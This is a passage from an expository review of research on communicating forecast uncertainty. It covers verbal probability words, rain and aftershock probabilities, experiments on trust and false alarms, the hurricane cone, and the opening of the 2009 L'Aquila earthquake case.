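These scores measure the forecast, and many people can die even after a very good one. Melissa killed 95 people across the region, 45 of them in Jamaica, where it did $8.8 billion of damage, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). Reinhart's preliminary count includes 43 deaths in Haiti, most of them caused by flooding, although the storm's centre never crossed the country. Errors in track and wind speed don't measure how well rain was forecast, but forecasters had warned of catastrophic flooding in south-western Haiti five days before the storm reached Jamaica.

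Comparing the death tolls of Otis and Melissa does not show how many lives Melissa's better forecast saved. Otis killed at least 52 people and left 32 missing, but it hit one city at night, while Melissa crossed an island and soaked its neighbours for days. The Eyewall gives much of the credit for limiting deaths in Jamaica to the country's own preparations. Researchers would have to estimate how many people would have died in the same storm without the forecast.

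Tornado scores have a similar gap. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the official targets are the same for a weak tornado in a field and a violent one in a town. A forecaster could raise the hit rate by warning of more weak tornadoes without saving anybody. IDA, a non-profit research institute that evaluated the tornado programme, recommended adding measures based on deaths and economic losses. It also found that NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, does not assess how well its tornado watches and warnings work as messages to the public.

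## Experiments on words, numbers and time windows

Comparing forecasts with the weather shows whether the probabilities are accurate, but not whether people understand the wording. To test wording, researchers usually write the same forecast in two ways, give each version to a randomly chosen group, and ask people what it means or what they would do. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between their answers very likely comes from the wording.

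### The numbers people give to words

A verbal probability is a word such as "likely" or "unlikely" used in place of a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, uses a table to define these words in its reports. "Unlikely" means a chance below 33%, and "very likely" means one above 90%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of these words on almost 11,000 people, in 25 samples and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and, for each, gave the probability they thought it conveyed and the lowest and highest it could mean. In all 25 samples, the answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, which made them too high for "very unlikely" and too low for "very likely".

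Some participants, chosen at random, read the sentences as published and could consult the panel's table. The others read versions that included the numbers, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". In the second group, more answers fell within the panel's ranges, people distinguished the words better, and answers in different languages were more alike. Both groups had access to the numbers, so the improvement came from putting them in the sentences.

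Budescu also thinks the panel's definitions are wrong because they are more extreme than ordinary usage. He and his colleagues drew new boundaries from the numbers that American participants assigned to the words as used in everyday life, then tested them on the Australian and British answers. About 40% of those answers fell within the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the panel's.

Verma, Howgego and Padma asked panel authors about the findings in 2014. One thought the panel should consider them carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and raised no serious objection. But people who each have a different number in mind for "likely" don't notice that they disagree, so they have no reason to object. Ravindranath also said the methods were "unlikely to be changed". The panel defines "unlikely"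 as a chance of up to 33%, but few people would have understood his remark that way.

The same problem affects warnings about natural hazards. In 2007 and 2008, New Zealand rehearsed its response to an imaginary eruption in Auckland, and one of the scientists' bulletins called an eruption "likely in the next 2-3 days". Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (*The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, 2011) later asked 179 people what numbers they would give the words in the panel's 2001 table. About half were scientists, and most of the others worked in fields such as civil defence, emergency services and utilities.

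| Word | Panel's range | Scientists whose best estimate fell in the range | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | below 1% | 8% | 5% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 72% | 54% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 75% | 68% |
| Medium likelihood | 33–66% | 88% | 87% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 64% | 63% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | 34% | 27% |
| Virtually certain | above 99% | 2% | 7% |

The words worked worst at the extremes of the scale, where the probabilities of rare disasters fall. In this table, the 0.1% chance of a megaquake off Sanriku in an ordinary week counts as "extremely unlikely", but hardly any participants, scientists or not, took that term to mean less than 1%. The sliding bar they used to answer may partly explain this, because it makes very small numbers hard to enter. Participants were recruited by email and bulletin, so the sample may not represent either profession.

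Forecasters don't agree among themselves either. In a Scottish avalanche study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional forecasters put "likely" at 48% on average, and 112 users of avalanche forecasts put it at 50%. But individual forecasters' answers ranged from 8% to 64%, which matters because a skier reads a bulletin written by one forecaster. No forecaster's answer reached the 66% at which the climate panel's "likely" begins.

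The meaning of probability words also varies between languages. In *Lost in translation?*, Chinese readers' interpretations of the panel's words were more varied than British readers' and further from the official ranges. Meaning also depends on the event. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a review of 327 studies, gives the example of someone who takes "a slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% but "a slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. People seem to let the severity of an event influence how they interpret a word that is supposed to convey only its probability.

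The choice between words and numbers can also affect decisions. Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether to evacuate a hypothetical town because of an eruption forecast, and fewer chose to evacuate when the forecast used words rather than numbers.

### Why "unlikely" can sound like "no"

"There is a small chance of flooding" and "flooding is unlikely" can both describe a 10% chance of flooding, but the first draws attention to the flood and the second to its absence. Psychologists call this the directionality of a phrase.

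*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought there was less scientific agreement behind an outcome described as "unlikely" than behind one described as having "a small probability". The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) adds that "there is a small chance" made people think about why the event might happen and gave them more confidence in the prediction. Euronews (2025) reported one explanation, that people use words like "unlikely" in conversation to disagree or express doubt. Someone who hears that scientists consider a large rise in sea level "unlikely" may therefore conclude that scientists doubt the research.

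"Improbable" is even worse. Ripberger and colleagues cite experiments in which people used it for events with a chance of about 1%, or for things that had never happened, whereas an expert might mean 10% or 20%. The difference between 1% and 20% matters a great deal to a household deciding whether to leave the coast.

The positive phrase is not necessarily the best choice for a forecaster. "A small chance" steers people towards the event just as "unlikely" steers them away, and a forecaster who picks it because it frightens people more is persuading them. Ripberger and colleagues found no direction that works best in every situation, and rated the research on directionality among the weakest they reviewed. The 2025 experiments are larger than most, but they concern climate science, where people often already have firm opinions, so the effect may differ for a storm three days away.

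The outcome that a numerical forecast names can also affect how accurate it seems. A forecast of a 70% chance of sun tends to seem more accurate than one of a 30% chance of rain, though they can be the same forecast.

### Thirty per cent of what?

Forecasters seldom explain what the 30% in a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" refers to. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in five cities whether the phrase meant rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

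Meteorologists mean the third. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. The most popular answer in all four European cities was "30% of the time", which would mean that it was certain to rain for about seven hours. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that three in ten meteorologists believed it would rain.

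Familiarity with such forecasts did not reliably help people understand them. Rain probabilities had appeared in the Dutch media since 1975, yet people in Amsterdam still preferred the interpretation "30% of the time". The Dutch weather institute may have added to the confusion by explaining the percentage on its website as both the forecaster's certainty and the number of places that would get rain. Only a fifth of respondents in a later German survey knew the correct meaning, according to Research in Germany's *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (2020).

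Some researchers think the public is less confused. A 1980 survey of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, concluded that they understood "30%" well enough but didn't know which event it referred to. Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota later argued that people reject the "days like tomorrow" answer because it is clumsy. When they instead offered "30% of simulations predict rain" as the correct answer, the vast majority chose it. Mylne (2023), in *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a review for the UK's Met Office, cites this as evidence that people can handle probabilities. The simulations answer is not quite right, because forecasters often correct the raw share of simulations before they publish it. Still, Juanchich and Sirota showed that most people can grasp that the number concerns *whether* it will rain.

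The confusion may also matter less than it seems, at least for rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked at what probability people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who understood the forecast said 56% on average, those who thought the percentage referred to time said 54%, and those who thought it referred to area said 51%. The confusion matters more for a hurricane, because someone who reads "a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds" as "30% of the region will have them" believes that a hurricane is certain to hit somewhere in the region.

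Experts themselves are not always consistent about which event a probability refers to. The US National Weather Service defines the chance of rain as the chance at any given point in the forecast area. A website for the Italian town of Sirmione explained it as the chance of rain *somewhere* in the region, which can be much higher. For example, if ten towns each have an independent 5% chance of a tornado, the chance that at least one is hit is about 40%.

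A useful warning has to name the event, the place and the time. Ripberger and colleagues suggest replacing "a low chance of tornadoes in the Oklahoma City metro area" with a 2% chance, and explaining that a tornado will occur within 25 miles of the reader on 1 in 50 such days. Earthquake forecasts need the same detail, because readers can easily mistake "a 5% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake in the region" for a 5% chance of severe shaking at home. Mylne says some people find the word "probability" mathematical and off-putting but are comfortable with "chance".

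### When in the window?

If a volcano is equally likely to erupt at any time in the next ten years, the risk is the same in the first year as in the tenth. To test whether people see it that way, Doyle and colleagues told participants that there was a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption either "in" or "within" the next ten years. They then asked them to rate the likelihood in particular years from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("virtually certain").

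| Average rating | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Within the next 10 years" | 4.71 | 4.85 | 4.89 | 4.55 |
| "In the next 10 years" | 4.60 | 4.92 | 5.12 | 4.77 |

Ratings rose towards the end of the window, although most people in both the "in" and "within" groups gave years 1 and 10 the same rating. With "in", 23 people rated year 10 higher and 6 rated year 1 higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With "within", the split was 16 to 8, which could be due to chance. Doyle and colleagues suggested that "within" might reduce the bias, but called the result preliminary. The evidence that the two words differ is weak, because effects of similar size can produce one clear result and one unclear one.

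More than half of each group made a larger mistake by rating the first year "likely" or "very likely". At a constant rate, a 68–88% chance over ten years is only 11–19% in any one year, which is "unlikely" in the panel's table. These people seem to have applied the ten-year figure to a single year.

A later study by Doyle, McClure and colleagues, *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, found the same shift towards the end of the window in forecasts for less than a week. Using the word "within" made no difference, and scientists did no better than anyone else. The bias is more dangerous in short windows because people may put off action they need to take today.

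McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015), in *A tale of two cities*, gave 102 people in Wellington and 98 in Christchurch expert forecasts for a Wellington earthquake over 50 years and for a large Christchurch aftershock. Aftershock risk falls from the start, but participants thought it rose at first and then levelled off. With the illustrative ETAS values used earlier, the direct chance of a magnitude 6 aftershock is about 9% on the first day after a magnitude 7 earthquake and about 2% over the next six days combined.

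The risk does not drop to zero, though. Michael (2012), in *Do aftershock probabilities decay with time?*, points out that if the aftershock rate is inversely proportional to the time elapsed, a window that lengthens in proportion to that time always contains the same expected number of aftershocks. Roughly as many occur between days 10 and 20 as between days 1 and 2, so a strong aftershock three weeks later would not be surprising.

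Participants judged the risk of the Wellington earthquake to be higher towards the end of the 50 years. This is an error if the rate is constant, but may be partly right if strain is building on a particular fault, as time-dependent models assume. Counting every such answer as a bias therefore assumes a constant rate.

Adding a shorter window is a more promising remedy than using "within". For *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020) surveyed people near Wellington, New Zealand (about 200, according to the NZ Herald). Adding a 24-hour "anchor" to a one-week aftershock forecast reduced the shift in perceived likelihood towards the end of the week. A seven-day anchor in a one-year earthquake forecast did not remove the shift. The USGS already publishes aftershock forecasts for a day, a week, a month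 and a year.

### The same hazard per week, per year and per 30 years

Readers respond differently to a 1% chance per year, a 1 in 5,200 chance per week and a 26% chance over 30 years, although all three describe the same risk. Several studies reviewed by Ripberger and colleagues found that a longer time frame made a small risk seem larger. Saying that an event *will* happen at some point in the next 10 to 30 years also made the risk seem larger, and it increased support for protective measures.

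Ripberger and colleagues describe this as a risk of overestimation, but the 26% is as accurate as the 1%. Either figure can mislead, depending on the decision. A home buyer with a 30-year mortgage may underestimate the danger after hearing only the yearly 1%, and a tourist staying for a week will probably overestimate it after hearing only the 26%.

Readers have to convert a return period into a probability themselves. In *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, EARTH Magazine quotes the hydrologist Richard Vogel, who says that the term gives many people a false sense of security. Some people think a 1% chance each year means a 1% chance over a century, but the chance over a century is 63%. A calculator from GFDRR, a disaster-risk partnership based at the World Bank, converts a return period into the chance of experiencing the event by a given age. The chance of experiencing a hundred-year flood by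 age 80 is about 55%.

Return periods can mislead people because they sound like a timetable. Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn (2018), in *Expressing flood likelihood*, ran two experiments in which they gave people either a return period or a probability, and varied how recently a flood had occurred. People given the return period judged a flood less likely if one had just happened and more likely if none had, as though the next were "due". This helps explain why Vogel worries about false security while Ripberger and colleagues warn that "once in X years" can exaggerate the risk. Both concerns can be valid, since people are more likely to feel falsely secure in a town that has just flooded and to overestimate the risk in one that hasn't flooded for decades.

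### Percentages, frequencies and "ten times the usual"

Specialists in risk communication such as Gerd Gigerenzer and David Spiegelhalter have often recommended frequencies, such as "3 out of 10", over percentages, but Ripberger and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either. In one study frequencies reduced errors, but the benefit mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether people knew which set of cases the number referred to. Naming those cases may therefore matter more than the format, since "1 in 100 weeks like this one" and "1% of weeks like this one" are both clearer than "1%".

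The form of a fraction also affects how large a risk seems. In one experiment, pregnant women thought a risk was higher when they saw it in a form like "1 in 200" than in one like "5 in 1,000", although they understood both equally well. Ripberger and colleagues advise forecasters to use percentages where possible and "1 in X" otherwise. The advice to use "1 in X" is debatable. People in a lottery study found it the easiest format to interpret, but in the first experiment it raised the perceived risk without improving understanding. It also makes comparisons awkward, because a larger X means a smaller risk. People are particularly likely to misread percentages, however, when events are very rare.

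For the 2026 Sanriku advisory, officials could give the absolute risk of a megaquake, 1%, or the relative risk, ten times the usual. Experiments comparing the two come mainly from medicine. In some, absolute figures improved accuracy, and in some they conveyed more urgency, but part of the public may find them confusing. These results may not apply to earthquakes, because a patient can compare a treatment's risk with that of another treatment, while few people know the chance of a megaquake in an ordinary week.

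The two figures also serve different purposes. A hospital deciding whether to move its equipment has to compare the 1% with its costs and losses, which it can't do with "ten times". But residents can't tell from the 1% alone that this week is unusual. Similarly, Mylne notes that most people would consider a 10% chance of a shower low, but that a 10% chance of a hurricane may count as very high because hurricanes are so rare and destructive. A warning can give both figures in the same units, as in "10 in 1,000 this week, compared with 1 in 1,000 in a normal week".

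People compare a forecast with the previous one even if the forecaster doesn't. A "moderate" risk worries them more if it was raised from "low" than if it was lowered from "high". An aftershock forecast that falls from 11% to 5% may therefore sound reassuring, although 5% is still many times the base rate.

### How strong the evidence is

Ripberger and colleagues rated each of the 327 studies on how well its participants represented the public, how well its design isolated cause and effect, and how close its subject was to weather. They published a version of the review in 2022 as *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*.

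The best-supported finding is that ordinary people can use simple probabilities and generally make better decisions with them than with a single stated outcome. There is also strong evidence for printing a number beside a verbal probability. Studies of words generally scored poorly, particularly those on directionality and on how severity affects a word's meaning. Studies of numbers had better designs, but their participants seldom represented the US population. Ripberger and colleagues list how people combine probability and severity when an event is unlikely but disastrous as a priority for new research. This question is central to warnings about earthquakes and major storms, and the strongest evidence does not address it.

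In a later review, *Communicating uncertain climate futures*, Craig, Taylor and colleagues examined 17 earlier reviews and also concluded that words alone work less well than numbers, and that a combination may be best. Most of those reviews dealt with health. The one on floods, which covered 57 studies, found almost no real research on how to communicate the risk. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2021), in *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, found that only 7 of 89 studies used nationally representative samples. Most were done online or in laboratories, with participants mainly from Europe and the United States.

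Nearly all of these experiments measure what people understand or what they say they would do. Understanding is worth measuring, because someone who thinks a 30% chance of rain means seven hours of rain has misread the forecast whatever happens next. Intentions are harder to interpret, because deciding to evacuate a hypothetical town has no consequences, while leaving a real one can mean losing a week's wages or abandoning a relative who refuses to go.

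McClure and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to prepare at different points in the window. Participants' estimates of the earthquake risk rose over the 50 years, but their stated likelihood of preparing stayed flat. Correcting the bias might therefore have changed what they believed about the risk without making them more likely to prepare.

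## Experiments on ranges, trust and false alarms

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested a common worry among forecasters that people who hear how uncertain a forecast is will trust it less or put off acting. They paid participants according to how well they decided, to give the laboratory decisions real consequences.

### The road-salting game

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports the main results, and LeClerc (2014) gives the details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Each of 304 students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 imaginary winter days, the student saw a forecast of the overnight low and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt. Anyone who did not salt paid a $6,000 penalty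 if the temperature fell to 32°F or below. The student saw the actual temperature before moving on to the next day. At the end, students received a real dollar for every $1,000 they had above what they would have had by salting every night, so a good player earned $5 to $10.

By the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 17%, since $1,000 is a sixth of $6,000. Each student saw one of four kinds of forecast. The table shows how far each group fell short of the best possible strategy, calculated from the true probabilities to exclude luck.

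| Forecast | Extra cost per day | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected low only, such as 35°F | $330 | 2.14 |
| Expected low, with advice on whether to salt | $293 | 2.21 |
| Expected low, with "a 20% chance" of freezing | $223 | 2.58 |
| Expected low, with freezing on "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.82 |

Adding a probability improved both decisions and trust, with no clear difference between percentages and frequencies. But the table covers only the 150 students who began with fairly accurate forecasts, off by 3.3°F on average, and then got forecasts with twice the error. Another 134 students got the bad forecasts first. In that group, the kind of forecast made no significant difference to decisions or trust, although LeClerc describes probabilities as insulation against distrust. Trust also stayed lower than in the first group even after the forecasts improved.

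Probabilities did help when forecasts became less accurate. LeClerc compared students' decisions on nights when salting was the right choice under both levels of error. Students without probabilities salted on 63% of those nights when errors were small and 58% when errors were large. For students with probabilities, the share rose from 64% to 72%.

Students who saw a percentage made worse decisions when the chance of freezing was low. When it was between 17% and 23%, they wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only the temperature. Those who saw percentages and described a cut-off for salting gave an average of about 31%, nearly twice the correct cut-off.

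Good advice hardly helped when it came without a probability. On the 60 nights with smaller errors, the program advised salting 42 times, but it froze on only 17 of those 42 nights, and students on average stopped following the advice after three nights. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained to some students how the program calculated its advice, and to others why following it would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation improved decisions or trust.

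In LeClerc's third experiment, students given both advice and probabilities did better than those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concluded that the combination worked best, but the experiment had no group that saw probabilities without advice. Students given the combination still left the roads unsalted on 51% to 60% of the nights when salting was only just worthwhile. In an earlier summary of the research, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) reported that advice added nothing beyond the probabilities.

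### Crying wolf in the laboratory

LeClerc suspected that false alarms had put students off the advice, and tested this with 388 more students. Joslyn and LeClerc published the experiment as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). The game now lasted 60 nights, 18 of them freezing, and the penalty was $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was 20% or more. The program advised different groups to salt at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance. Half of each group also saw the probability. The compliance score in the table compares how often students followed the advice with how often students without advice made the same choice. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

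| Chance at which the program advised salting | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance rose only up to a point. The program with the fewest false alarms missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students gave it the highest trust rating but ignored its advice. Surveys of trust in a warning service may therefore be poor predictors of whether people will follow its warnings.

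LeClerc then compared two ways of improving the 20% program. Raising its threshold to 30% had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance. Adding the probability cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night and raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, though that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment covered only false alarm ratios between 53% and 68%. The ratio for tornado warnings, about 70%, is just above that range, but if one megaquake advisory in a hundred precedes a megaquake, the ratio for those advisories is 99%. A false alarm in the game also cost only imaginary money, whereas a real one can leave a family paying for several nights in a motel, so the effect on real evacuations could differ.

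### Predictive intervals

A forecaster can also state a predictive interval, such as a low of 41°F with an 80% chance that the actual low will be between 36°F and 46°F. Sonia Savelli and Joslyn tested such forecasts in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (2013). Compared with people who saw a single temperature, people who saw intervals were better at spotting unreliable forecasts, were more decisive, and expected a narrower range of temperatures. People who see only a single figure assume that it could be wrong, and they tend to overestimate by how much.

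Savelli and Joslyn drew the interval as a vertical bracket with the expected temperature in the middle, next to a key that explained each number, but 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. According to Joslyn and Savelli, in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), people made this mistake at about the same rate when the researchers tried broken lines, blurred ends, a bracket facing the other way and a key inside the picture. The mistake nearly disappeared when they replaced the picture with text, and 94% of people identified the expected temperatures correctly.

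Joslyn and Savelli call this a deterministic construal error, which means mistaking a picture of uncertainty for a picture of a definite quantity. They think it happens because one outcome is easier to think about than many. In one study they cite, a third of professional weather forecasters made the same mistake, thinking that deeper colour on a map meant heavier rain when it meant a higher chance of rain.

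Most studies would miss the error because researchers tell participants beforehand that the picture shows uncertainty. Savelli and Joslyn found it by accident when they asked participants for the most likely temperature.

### Ranges, caveats and trust

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty about a figure damages trust in it. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people as 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others saw a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

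| Average rating, 1 to 7, all three topics | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across four experiments, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and had almost no effect on trust in its source. Adding a caveat lowered trust in the number nearly four times as much. On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article that gave the unemployment rate in different forms. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than those who saw only "3.9%" did, but trusted it just as much. In the experiment on immigration, people's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

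Van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide, but the width did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Without context, readers probably can't tell whether a range is wide. However, a 2025 review of health research, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, reports that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. That would be a problem for earthquake forecasters, whose honest ranges are usually wide.

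Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, extended the work to forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020 they told 2,309 people in the UK either how many people had died per day in the past week or how many would probably die per day in the next. A wide range for the coming week, from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day, did not reduce trust in the forecast or in the people who made it. A vague caveat reduced trust in the number. They also cite an earlier study, however, in which people expressed less trust in scientists after reading a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after reading a single number.

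None of the ranges in these studies increased trust, whereas probabilities did in the salting game, probably because the students saw what happened each night. After a night at 30°F, a forecast of 35°F looks wrong unless it also gave a chance of freezing, such as 20%. People who read one article about unemployment never find out how accurate the figure was, so they can't see whether the article was right to call it uncertain. Residents of a hurricane coast are more like the salting students, because they can compare forecasts with outcomes more often than people in earthquake country, who are more like the newspaper readers.

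### Uncertainty about the probability itself

Forecasters may be unsure of the probability of an earthquake as well as whether one will happen. Suppose forecasters in one town are confident that the chance is 10%, while those in another think it is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average is 10% in both towns, so the cost-loss rule leads to the same precautions in each if people must decide today. But the second town's forecast is much more likely to change when new data arrive, so a council there that does not have to decide immediately might sensibly wait before rebuilding a school.

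Japan's two published ranges for the Nankai Trough express this kind of uncertainty. Hardly anyone has tested how people respond to it. The salting game used probabilities that were correct by design, and the unemployment experiments were about a present fact.

Kerr and colleagues tested the effect of ranges on trust in an experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Their text said that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some versions added a range of 10% to 34%, which for someone of that age is a range around a probability. Adding the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in the source. A vague caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12. The experiment did not ask people to make a decision, so it doesn't show whether a 75-year-old would act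 on the 10%, the 17% or the 34%.

People generally prefer risks with known probabilities to risks with unknown ones, so they might treat a range as worse than its average. They might also remember only one end of the range. Little research has tested whether residents would prepare differently for "a 1% chance" and "a chance of between 0.5% and 2%".

Researchers have recently begun to study how people use several forecasts that disagree. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, examined how different ways of charting uncertainty affect people's decisions. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (2026) compared five kinds of chart and noted that little is known about how people combine competing forecasts. *Striking a Balance* (2026) tested charts that partly merge the forecasts, a compromise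 between showing every one and showing only a summary. All three papers deal with charts, so they offer little guidance on wording warnings.

### The hurricane cone

The best-known picture of forecast uncertainty is the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws for each storm. Before 2002, its maps showed the forecast track as a single line, and PreventionWeb recounts that experts had to urge people not to "focus on the skinny line". The cone adds the likely error around that line. According to the center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters draw a circle around the storm's expected position at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. Each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the center's forecast errors that far ahead over the past five years, and the cone encloses all the circles.

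The cone shows only where the centre of the storm will probably go. The centre has about a one in three chance of being outside the circle for any given time. The circles are based on past forecast errors, so they are the same size for every Atlantic storm in a season, however hard the storm is to forecast.

The cone also leaves out the size of the storm. Suppose the three-day circle has a radius of 180 kilometres and tropical-storm winds extend 250 kilometres from the centre. A town 400 kilometres from the forecast track could get those winds even if the centre stayed inside the circle. The cone narrows as track forecasts improve, but the winds and flooding reach as far as before. A town near the edge can be inside the cone one year and outside it a few years later, for an identical storm on the same track.

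Many people think the cone shows the size of the storm. Joslyn and Savelli describe experiments in which people who saw a cone expected a larger and more damaging hurricane than people who saw the same forecast as a set of possible tracks. Because the cone widens with time, the storm can seem to be growing. Even some emergency managers have misread it this way. Someone just outside the cone who makes this mistake would think the danger stops at its edge.

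Drawing a set of possible tracks reduces this mistake but introduces another. People think their town will suffer more damage if one of the lines happens to cross it, although the lines are only a sample. Other comparisons also give mixed results:

- *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* (2019) found that people estimated probabilities with the least bias when they saw the individual runs of an ensemble. Summary charts led them to overestimate.
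- Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues (2020), in *Designing environmental uncertainty information for experts and non-experts*, asked 138 people to choose between a cheap ship and an expensive one that could break thicker ice. Three kinds of chart and a written probability led to similar choices, although people saw different amounts of uncertainty in them.

Mulder and colleagues also reported that experts chose more rationally than non-experts, but this result is doubtful. They counted the large ship as the right choice only above a 56% chance of thick ice. But under the costs they gave participants, the two ships are equally good at 50%, one of the three probabilities they tested.

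In 2026 the National Hurricane Center changed the standard version of its cone to show warnings for inland areas as well as the coast, after a trial in 2024 and 2025. It cites strong support from users, but Joslyn and Savelli point out that people's belief that they understand a chart is a poor guide to whether they do.

The agency also introduced an experimental cone for the 2026 season. It uses ellipses instead of circles because forecasts can be wrong about both a storm's speed and its direction, and the two errors differ in size. It also covers 90% of the likely tracks rather than 67%, according to Ocean News' *National Hurricane Center to Issue New Forecast Cone Graphics*. The centre of a storm would then hit fewer towns that had been outside the cone. But people who think the cone shows the storm's size may now think the storm is even bigger.

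### Whether uncertainty encourages delay

A range can give people an excuse to put off acting. Someone who doesn't want to leave home can hear "20% to 90%" and settle on the 20%, or decide to wait until the experts agree. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's existing beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected how they interpreted a numerical range. Professionals may also wait for high probabilities. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey that asked German emergency managers how probable a hypothetical storm would have to be before they started preparing. About 30% of them chose a probability of 50%, and about 35% chose 70%. Earthquake forecasts almost never reach those probabilities.

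The experiments give this argument only limited support. People with predictive intervals were more decisive than people with a single temperature, and when the salting forecasts got worse, the students without probabilities salted less. Joslyn and Savelli also describe studies of tornado warnings that compared probability maps with a plain outline of the warned area. The probability maps made people more likely to protect themselves where the chance was above 50% or 60%. At lower probabilities, people responded about equally to both kinds of map, so the low numbers did not make them complacent.

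The salting students' reluctance to act on a chance of about 20% is the best evidence for the argument, but those students saw a single percentage, not a range. They set too high a threshold for acting, and a single precise figure would not prevent that. None of these experiments measured delay directly. The salting game required a decision every night, and the trust surveys required none. In a real emergency, people can wait for the next forecast. Waiting can be sensible three days before a hurricane, because each new forecast narrows down where the storm will go, but it makes much less sense after a large earthquake, when the risk of a strong aftershock is highest in the first hours.

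## What people did after real warnings

People who receive real warnings have their homes and wages at stake, and researchers can't randomly assign who gets which message. Sometimes researchers can observe what people did from phone locations, border counts or casualty records. More often, they ask people months later, when the outcome is known, what they did, or ask what they would do next time.

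### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy with many old stone buildings, since the start of 2009. A local technician who measured radon gas had predicted a damaging earthquake, and people in the nearby town of Sulmona became frightened at the end of March, but nothing happened there. On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck L'Aquila. The head of Italy's civil protection department arranged for leading scientists to meet in the city the next day, and in a recorded phone call he described the meeting as a media operation.

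Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television interviewer that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. This was wrong, since a cluster of small earthquakes makes a large one slightly more likely. He also agreed with the interviewer that people could have a glass of wine in the meantime. Residents heard the interview, but the scientists were more careful in the meeting itself. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, the head of the national geophysics institute, called a large earthquake unlikely in the short term but said that nobody could rule it out.

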